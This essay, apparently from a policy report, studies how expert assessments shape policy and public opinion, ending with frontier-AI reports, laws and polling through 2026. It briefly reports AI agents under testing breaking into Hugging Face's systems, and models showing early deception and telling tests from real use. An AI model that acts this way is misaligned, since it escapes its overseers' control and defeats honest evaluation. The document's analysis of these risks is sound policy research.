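Some of the promises had led to action. Officials had persuaded companies to limit nanomaterials in waste and to hold off using iron nanoparticles to clean polluted soil until more was known about the risks. The Environment Agency knew of no such use in Britain, although several contractors had shown interest. One manufacturer, Thomas Swan, was storing its carbon nanotube waste while it waited for official guidance. Britain also led the international committee on nanotechnology standards. These are modest examples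 of instrumental use, and they happened without public pressure or a disaster. But production was still very small, so companies gave up little by being cautious.

The government did much less about research. Over five years it had spent about £3 million, or £0.6 million a year, on the toxicity, health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, but the academies had asked for at least £5–6 million a year. One research council alone was awarding £40 million a year for nanotechnology research. The five-year figure includes some time before the 2004 report, so it understates any later increase. British agencies had also gained access to £35.3 million of European research by contributing £643,000. But the Council for Science and Technology found that toxicologists knew little more than they had two years earlier.

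The council blamed the way the government funded research more than a lack of concern. Ministers had left toxicity studies to compete for ordinary research grants, which favor novel work over routine safety tests. A coordinating group had identified 19 research priorities but had no money for any of them.

In March 2006, about 100 people in Germany went to hospital after using a sealant spray called Magic-Nano. The incident could have become a focusing event, but investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the danger turned out to come from inhaling an ordinary aerosol. The council reported that the incident had little effect on German investment in nanotechnology.

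The Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies* (2007) welcomed the review's support for many of the academies' concerns. This agreement was not wholly independent, because the academies had submitted evidence to the review. However, the reviewers also heard from industry, campaigners and officials, and the evidence on research was almost unanimous.

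*Nano research on a nano scale rate of progress* (2009) cites an estimate that governments, industry associations and insurers had carried out some 50 reviews since 2004. The British government's voluntary scheme for companies to report their nanomaterials attracted only about a dozen submissions in two years. The council had advised ministers to consider a compulsory scheme if that happened, but they did not introduce one. In 2009 the European Union decided to require labels on cosmetics containing nanomaterials, a measure much like one the academies had recommended, though many other bodies had also asked for it by then.

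### Audiences, recommendations and follow-up

| | Doomsday Clock | Pandemic preparedness reports | Nanotechnology report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named audience | Leaders of major powers, and citizens everywhere | Governments, donors and international bodies | The British government, which had commissioned it |
| Concrete recommendations | Yes, but many require rival states to agree | Yes, many of them expensive | Yes, from cheap precautions to a research budget |
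| Visible harm | No nuclear attack since 1945 | Repeated outbreaks | None confirmed by the 2007 review |
| Follow-up checks | The Bulletin's own yearly statement | Country evaluations and the board's later reports | Independent reviews that the government had agreed to |

The nanotechnology report led to inexpensive precautions even though no harm was yet visible, probably because it made specific requests to a government that had asked for advice and expected a review. Even so, it did not secure the research money. Governments spent more on pandemic preparedness after Ebola, and more again after COVID-19. The Doomsday Clock has the most publicity, but the evidence that it affects policy is the weakest of the three. Its goal is also the hardest to achieve, since one government cannot carry out an arms treaty alone.

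These cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, and no well-known study of any of them estimates what would have happened without the warnings. The 2007 nanotechnology review comes closest because it compared each promise with what ministers spent and did, but its task was to find out whether they had kept their promises, not whether they would have acted anyway.

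## How governments have used reports on frontier AI

Governments first commissioned a joint report on frontier AI in 2023, so historians have not yet had time to do the kind of interviews and archive work that the ozone histories are based on. But the laws, the summit dates and many of the officials' explanations are public. We can use these records to rule out some claims about what the reports achieved and identify a few decisions that a report probably influenced.

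### The International AI Safety Report

A summit at Bletchley Park, England, called for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helps run the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had an interim version ready in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. In that version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), he credits 75 experts and notes that the British government agreed to give the writers complete independence.

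Two full editions followed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Between the two, the team issued short updates, one in October 2025 on new AI capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management (*Second key update*, Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

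The process is much simpler than the IPCC's. About 30 people write the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and an advisory panel with one nominee from each participating country. The writers then make the changes they consider appropriate. Governments do not go through a summary line by line, which means they cannot soften its wording but also have not agreed to it.

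The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. In 2024 Bengio left it to policymakers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks and to decide how cautious to be when the evidence is ambiguous. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to contribute experts, but someone else has to turn the findings into legislation. Both full editions also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Ministers can quote this dilemma to argue either for or against a law.

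### Which findings escalated

The table compares three findings in the interim report and the two full editions.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | In tests, one system sometimes planned weapons production better than experts with internet access | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
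| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can handle tasks of low and medium complexity, and has exploited some software flaws unaided | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the necessary abilities | The same consensus, with modest advances towards those abilities | Current systems still lack the abilities, but more models can tell a test from real use |

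Of the findings that escalated, the one on cyberattacks had the best evidence, which moved from laboratory tests to actual misuse. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people misuse their products but also decide what to publish. Over time, the reports expressed more confidence that attackers use AI, but both full editions left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, and neither reached a view on whether computer networks are less safe overall.

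The statements on biological weapons are harder to compare. In 2024 researchers had not shown that AI helped people more than the internet did, while by 2026 companies had not ruled out that it gave novices meaningful help. Both could be true of the same model if the tests were inconclusive, so part of the change is a shift in the burden of proof. The models had also improved, and one company had raised its own risk rating from low to medium before the first full edition. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless found it hard to judge how much a lack of materials still holds people back.

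The conclusion on loss of control hardly changed in two years, although the evidence behind it did. At the 2026 launch, Yoshua Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*), referring to early signs of deception and of models detecting that they are being tested. Four months earlier, in the first update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had cautioned that such evidence came from a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories.

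Forecasts about jobs did not escalate in the same way. The 2024 and 2025 reports warned that many people could lose their current jobs. The 2026 report found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Bengio and his colleagues also narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. More of the text therefore deals with weapons, hacking and loss of control, which would make the report seem more alarming even if the writers had changed none of their judgements. A researcher who measured its tone by counting words, as Barkemeyer and colleagues did with the IPCC's summaries, would have to allow for the narrower scope.

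Even a simple measure of progress can mislead someone who compares publications. In October 2025 the team reported that AI could complete programming tasks that take a person over two hours, with a 50% success rate. In February 2026 it gave the figure as about half an hour, but for tasks that AI could complete "reliably". *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), issued to journalists on the day of the February launch, stated that AI could do some tasks of "multiple hours" but gave no success rate.

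### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports on the benefits and risks of non-military AI, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports must not prescribe policy. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

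The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before UN members met in Geneva for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about what scientists do not know, and it does not estimate how likely the harm is.

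In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief on a single event. In July, AI agents (systems that can act on a computer with little supervision) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that were all present in a real system that July: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

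The February report and the September brief define loss of control differently, so the brief does not necessarily mark a sharp escalation from the February finding that current systems lack the abilities needed for it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident could meet the UN panel's definition without meeting the one used by Bengio and colleagues.

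Press coverage also made the panel's wording stronger, as it had with climate reports. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a matter of corporate governance. This made the panel appear to demand a policy, although it has a rule against prescribing policy.

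Panel members were themselves worried about exaggeration. On the day they released the brief, several criticised apocalyptic statements by people who had left AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio argued that anyone who shouts about the danger invites others to shout back, and asked for a discussion that includes the uncertainty.

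### Whether the United States backed the 2026 edition

The United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, as news outlets reported and Bengio confirmed. The 2025 advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel lists 29 countries, the same ones except the United States, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also gives the number as 29. The official announcement refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate but makes the change easy to miss because it also counts the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

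Backing the report commits a government to little. It names one adviser, who comments on the draft and does not endorse any policy. When the United States withdrew, the report lost one official's comments, but scientists at American universities continued to contribute. Having a nominee also does not commit China to the findings. The American withdrawal still matters because most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government can more easily dismiss a report it had no part in.

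The Trump administration's stated objections, like George W. Bush's objections to Kyoto, mostly do not depend on whether the expert findings are correct. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation in New Delhi two weeks after the report came out. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : les États-Unis ne veulent pas entendre parler d'une gouvernance mondiale* quotes him as totally rejecting global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy would hold the technology back, and that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries.

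### California's own report and the laws that followed

The clearest example of instrumental use comes from a report California commissioned. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and accept liability for some disasters. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended more transparency, protection for employees who report dangers, and a system for reporting serious incidents.

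State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a new one, SB 53, before the legislature. Its first version included whistleblower protections and a proposal for a public computing centre. Three weeks after the experts' report came out, he added requirements that large developers publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 that September and said it built on the report's recommendations.

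Here the text of a bill changed soon after a report, in the direction the report had advised, and the people responsible cited the report as a reason. Few of the climate cases offer such direct evidence. But the ideas were older, since SB 1047 already included safety plans and incident reporting when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, before any edition of the International AI Safety Report. The California experts' main contribution was probably political, because it gave a governor who had rejected a strict bill grounds to sign a milder one.

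The international report contributed less directly. The California experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the same three groups that Bengio's team uses. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California group's two lead writers, had also worked on the 2024 and 2025 international reports, and the other, Scott Singer, joined the international team for the 2026 edition. This is conceptual use, and the ideas spread through people as much as through a document, as Clark and colleagues would expect. But Bommasani studies AI policy and would have known most of the evidence anyway.

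New York's RAISE Act is further removed from the work of California's experts than California's own law is. Legislators passed it in June 2025 in a stricter form than California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. She said the result built on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. The final text therefore drew most directly on another state's law. Any influence California's experts had on New York could have come through that law, without New York's officials reading the experts' work, and a count of citations would miss it.

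These laws prompted a federal order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes. Many legal experts doubt that a president can override state laws without Congress, but the threat alone may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

### The European code of practice

The European Union decided to regulate frontier AI before any international report on it had been published. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out. The Act's preamble already listed misuse, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks among the risks of the most capable models, and credited "international approaches" with identifying them. The reports came too late to influence that passage, though the Bletchley summit may have done so.

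Reports on frontier AI could have affected the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers very similar risks.

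Bengio also chaired the group that drafted the code's technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the interim report and the first full edition. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the international report, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The same people were working on both texts at once, so it makes little sense to ask which influenced the other. This is conceptual use, and it supports the view that an assessment has much of its influence before publication. The evidence would be stronger if the EU had chosen these experts because of the report. But Bengio was one of the world's most cited computer scientists long before he chaired the report, so the EU might well have invited him anyway.

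### Summits from Seoul to New Delhi

The interim report came out four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Officials and companies must have negotiated most of that promise before the report came out, so its publication cannot have led to the promise, although some officials may have seen drafts.

The reports were more useful afterwards for checking whether companies kept their promises. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year, but the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain. Britain's nanotechnology review had a similar role, but ministers had agreed in advance to answer to it.

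At the Paris summit of February 2025, more than 60 governments signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, as Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reports. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. The British government objected that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security, a subject covered at length in the report that Britain had commissioned for the summit.

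Ministers have also used the reports symbolically. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, connects it with trust, adoption and prosperity. In another, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw connects AI safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power. He also mentions testing and safety thresholds, but both men mostly link the report to goals their governments already had. Vaishnaw later said there was "huge consensus" on the New Delhi declaration and hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse it, according to Common Dreams. Countries may agree more readily to a text that requires little of them.

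The names of the summits changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, a change Kratsios welcomed. Lawfare describes a similar turn in the G7, from safety back towards prosperity. The language of international meetings became milder even as the reports' findings on weapons and hacking grew stronger. This counts against the idea that increasingly serious findings push governments steadily towards action, at least at summits. California, New York and the EU adopted rules during the same two years, so summit declarations alone would have given the wrong impression of policy as a whole.

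### Reports, new models and incidents

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park agree to support a scientific report |
| May 2024 | Interim report; companies make safety commitments in Seoul |
| January–February 2025 | First full edition; the United States and Britain refuse to sign the Paris declaration |
| July–December 2025 | European code of practice, UN panel, California and New York laws, two updates to the report |
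| February 2026 | Second full edition; the United States rejects global governance of AI in New Delhi |
| 5 May 2026 | The United States announces agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release |
| 1–7 July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report and first Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| July 2026 | AI agents that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face's systems |
| August 2026 | Members of Congress ask why the American testing centre has stopped publishing its results |
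| 21 September 2026 | UN panel's brief on the July incident, days before a Security Council briefing on AI |
| September–October 2026 | France seeks a G7 group on testing and incidents, and the United States does not join |
| By 8 November 2026 | The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force and ordered a report on risks |

The European code and both state laws came before the incident of July 2026 and followed no comparable accident. In the pandemic and nuclear cases, by contrast, governments mostly acted after a disaster or a crisis. However, the rules require fairly little of companies. Several developers published safety frameworks before California required them to, much as British manufacturers agreed to cheap precautions on nanoparticles.

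A particular product, rather than a report, prompted the American testing agreements of May 2026. The Commerce Department announced that the companies would give government scientists new models to check for security flaws. Officials said they wanted to identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal With Google, Microsoft* attributes growing concern in the government to powerful systems such as Anthropic's Mythos model. Three months earlier, the administration had declined to back an international report that covered the same danger of AI-assisted hacking. The department soon removed the announcement from its website and gave no reason.

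A new model may influence officials more than a report or an accident does. It lets them see an ability that they would otherwise have to take on trust from experts, before anyone has been harmed. Ozone politics had no real equivalent. But earlier reports may have helped officials understand what they were seeing, and this would not show in the reasons they gave publicly.

Governments did more after July, but not all in the same direction. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control agents. The White House told the AP that President Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. It gave continued American leadership as an aim. The federal centre that tests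 AI models had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think the centre could gain influence and money.

Governments can also use an assessment as a reason to wait. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, its digital minister, told the French Senate that six members were ready for a joint statement but the United States asked to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which cites Politico Europe. The Reagan administration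 had likewise asked for more research before any new sulphur controls. An unnamed White House official gave a different reason, calling the French plan vague and potentially bureaucratic. France intends to reopen the talks in December, and the American position after the assessment is finished will be a fair test of whether the United States delayed because it wanted more evidence.

The UN's activity is hard to attribute to the incident, because much of it was already on the calendar. Brookings counts a G7 summit with AI executives, the Global Dialogue in Geneva and several other large meetings within about six weeks that summer, all planned by governments beforehand. World leaders also come to New York every September. But the incident did determine the subject of the panel's first brief, and because the panel existed, diplomats had an independent account of the incident within about ten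 weeks.

Reports and incidents therefore partly depend on each other for their effect. The July breach made many more ministers want the panel's opinion, because few could judge for themselves whether it was an ordinary security lapse or a sign of something worse. The panel told them it was both, and that the second was more serious.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

The idea of a permanent scientific body on AI is older than the current series of reports. Canada and France proposed an international panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018. The United States held back at first, and in 2020 the plan became a looser organisation, the Global Partnership on AI. In October 2023, a group that included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google head Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Supporters argue that governments cannot agree on rules while they disagree about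 the facts, and that many countries have too few specialists to assess the technology themselves.

The UN panel is the closest equivalent to an IPCC for AI so far. In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford recommended that the UN produce a broad assessment while a separate group of scientists continued to study the risks, which is roughly what has happened. Bommasani would give a larger role to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where researchers could organise the work themselves.

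Critics doubt that a body as slow as the IPCC could keep up with AI. Bengio's team finished writing the first full edition of its report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their assessments. By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough.

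Short updates are a reasonable answer to this objection, but they get less review. The UN panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version", and Bengio acknowledged in 2024 that not all his sources had been peer-reviewed. More frequent publication also gives the public more warnings to get used to, though that matters less if the updates are meant for officials who read them as part of their job.

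Others worry about capture, in which the companies or governments with the most at stake control the findings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and a Google DeepMind executive sits on the UN panel. The writers do not have to make the changes reviewers request. But the reviewers from AI companies work for the firms that make the product, unlike the industry engineers on the ozone panels, who came from companies that used CFCs.

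Excluding them would not solve the problem. The finding on biological weapons depends heavily on tests that companies ran on their own models, and no outside panel could have reached it if the companies had kept the results secret. Independent testing by governments would help more than changing the membership, so the American centre's silence hurts every assessment that could have used its work.

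Because the United States opposes global governance of AI, line-by-line approval by governments, like the IPCC's, could produce a weak text or none. Both existing bodies avoid this by not asking governments for approval, but a government can then ignore the findings without contradicting anything it has signed.

The other difficulty is that scientists disagree about the risks. Climate researchers also disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, but they have a physical theory and more than a century of measurements. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio reported that some experts considered a loss of control within several years implausible, while others thought it likely. An average would have represented almost none of them, so the report describes the range of views. Its contributors include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity,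 and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly.

Reporting the range of expert views is more honest than forcing a consensus, but it lets officials cite whichever expert agrees with them. Ozone policy moved from competing national reports to one international assessment, but AI policy may be moving in the opposite direction. If Trump's science advisers reach different conclusions from the UN panel, governments will be able to quote the report they prefer, as they once could with ozone.

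## Public attention to AI risk after reports and after incidents

Counting news stories measures public attention less well for AI risk than for climate change. A search for "climate change" finds mostly articles about a problem, but a search for "artificial intelligence" also finds product reviews, share tips and stories about students who cheat. A bigger AI story may also dominate the news in the week a report comes out. The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025. Two days earlier, Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. AI coverage would have been heavy that week even without the report. Search data have the same problem, and Google Trends shows only interest relative to a term's own peak, not how many people searched.

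Polls that repeat the same question wording are easier to interpret, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. Most of these polls measure concern, which can stay the same while attention changes.

### Concern before and after the reports

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first two readings come from YouGov's April and November 2023 polls. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the third, and YouGov (2025) gives the last two.

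| Date of poll | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Open letter asking for a pause, late March |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Bletchley summit, early November |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% | First full report, late January |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | |

Concern was practically the same in March 2025 as before the first full report. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for its June poll, so the margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points. The report could therefore have raised concern by a few points without the polls detecting it. The polls could also have missed a rise that lasted only two weeks in February.

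Over the same winter, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 40%. The report covered everyday harms as well as catastrophes, so its publication does not easily explain why only one of the two measures changed.

Pew Research Center (2026) asks a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults, according to the polling firm SSRS (2026).

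Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its next one the following summer. In between, millions of people tried the chatbot and AI researchers published two prominent open letters. A yearly poll cannot show which of these mattered more. The flat results afterwards are more informative, because they span the interim report and both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. None of these reports was followed by a lasting shift large enough for Pew's surveys to detect.

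Less evidence is available for the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026. YouGov (2026) polled Americans ten days later and found no significant change since September in how many expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. This is a poor test of the report's influence, because the report found no effect of AI on overall employment. Questions about weapons, hacking or loss of control would be a better test. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters taken at the end of February, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, but a single poll cannot show whether that concern changed after the report.

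The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a stronger design, asking largely the same people the same AI questions in February–March and June–July 2026. But the first wave began two weeks after the report's release, so the panel has no pre-release baseline.

Heavy coverage also does not always change what people think of when they hear about AI. During the 2023 Bletchley summit, when newspapers carried many warnings about human survival, only 18% of Britons told YouGov that they first thought of such risks when they heard about AI. Half first thought of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially the same as in its previous poll.

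### Open letters

The letter of March 2023 called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. YouGov ran its first poll on extinction within two weeks of the letter. Many Americans were worried, but the series has no earlier poll for comparison. About 60% of the public supported a six-month pause, and support stayed between 58% and 61% across three wordings of the question.

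In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In Pew's surveys, concern rose by only two points between June 2025, before the statement, and June 2026, after it. The effect of the July 2026 letter is even harder to isolate, because the UN panel's first report and the break-in at Hugging Face came in the same month.

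### After the disclosures of summer 2026

Polls became much more frequent in September 2026. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

The clearest measure of attention comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even a much lower figure would be high for a dispute about technology policy. The question covered only the companies' call for a slowdown, so the result does not show how many people had heard of the UN panel or the International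 AI Safety Report.

In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Ipsos first asked in March. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the difference is almost 4 points, so the rise may be due to chance. If the rise is real, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown probably contributed more than the break-in, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in before the August poll.

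The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had heard of the same incidents, so the incidents alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The split resembles the effect of elite cues on climate opinion, though two surveys three years apart cannot prove that such cues caused it.

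The division is also either recent or dependent on how the poll questions are worded. In the Fox News poll of early 2026, 58% of Republicans feared that AI would take control, a higher share than among voters overall. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20% of adults saw a significant risk.

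In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is four points below Politico's combined 37%, but the difference is little evidence that fear was subsiding, because the two questions had different answer choices.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing worry after a series of warnings in September. By then the warnings were tied to the incidents, because people who resigned or called for a slowdown could cite the July incidents.

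### Worry without priority

Many people who think AI could end humanity do not treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

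Only about 2% of voters therefore both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. They were roughly a third of those who ranked it highly, and the rest must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

Jain's figures are consistent with a milder conclusion than the title of his article. Voters may think a disaster likely in fifty years and still care more about this month's rent. They may also see no way to address the risk by voting. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which few people thought either party was better at handling AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's model of how people respond to threats, people who believe they can't control a danger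 put it out of mind.

People's stated priorities depend heavily on how pollsters ask about them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But they rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing among them. Most also said the same about economic growth and the environment.

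Gallup's monthly poll is a far more demanding test of public attention, because people must name the country's most important problem without a list to choose from. In February 2026, when the second International AI Safety Report was published, 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026).

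Britons similarly expect AI to cause problems but rank other national issues higher. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June that 81% of adults thought AI would make it hard to tell whether news was fake (ONS, 2026). But their top national issues were the cost of living, the health service and the economy, in the same order as ten months before (ONS, 2025).

People also weigh AI's risks against what they want from it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop development completely. A politician who reads only the extinction figures would overestimate how much the public would give up to reduce the danger.

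### Whether people have tired of the warnings

In three American survey series, concern about AI fell after 2023 and then rose again. In YouGov's surveys, concern about extinction dropped by 10 points before rising again in June 2025. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among employed adults polled by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

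An analyst whose data ended in early 2025 could have attributed this fall to fatigue, as someone looking at climate polls in 2010 might have done. But the effect of the 2023 letters, a burst of unusually prominent warnings, may also have decayed. Some people may also have become less afraid as they used chatbots and nothing terrible happened. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of weekly users expected AI to benefit society and 27% expected harm, which made them much more optimistic than other Americans.

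Familiarity doesn't explain the later rise, however. Gallup found that more Americans considered themselves knowledgeable about AI in 2026 than in 2024, yet attitudes toward AI had worsened. The change was largest among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Concern about AI in the YouGov and Quinnipiac series began to recover before the incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents cannot have caused the recovery. The recovery is evidence against the idea that the public cares steadily less as it hears more warnings, but like the recovery in climate concern after 2010, it does not rule out habituation.

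### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

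Headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones, according to the University of Zurich, where Hoes works.

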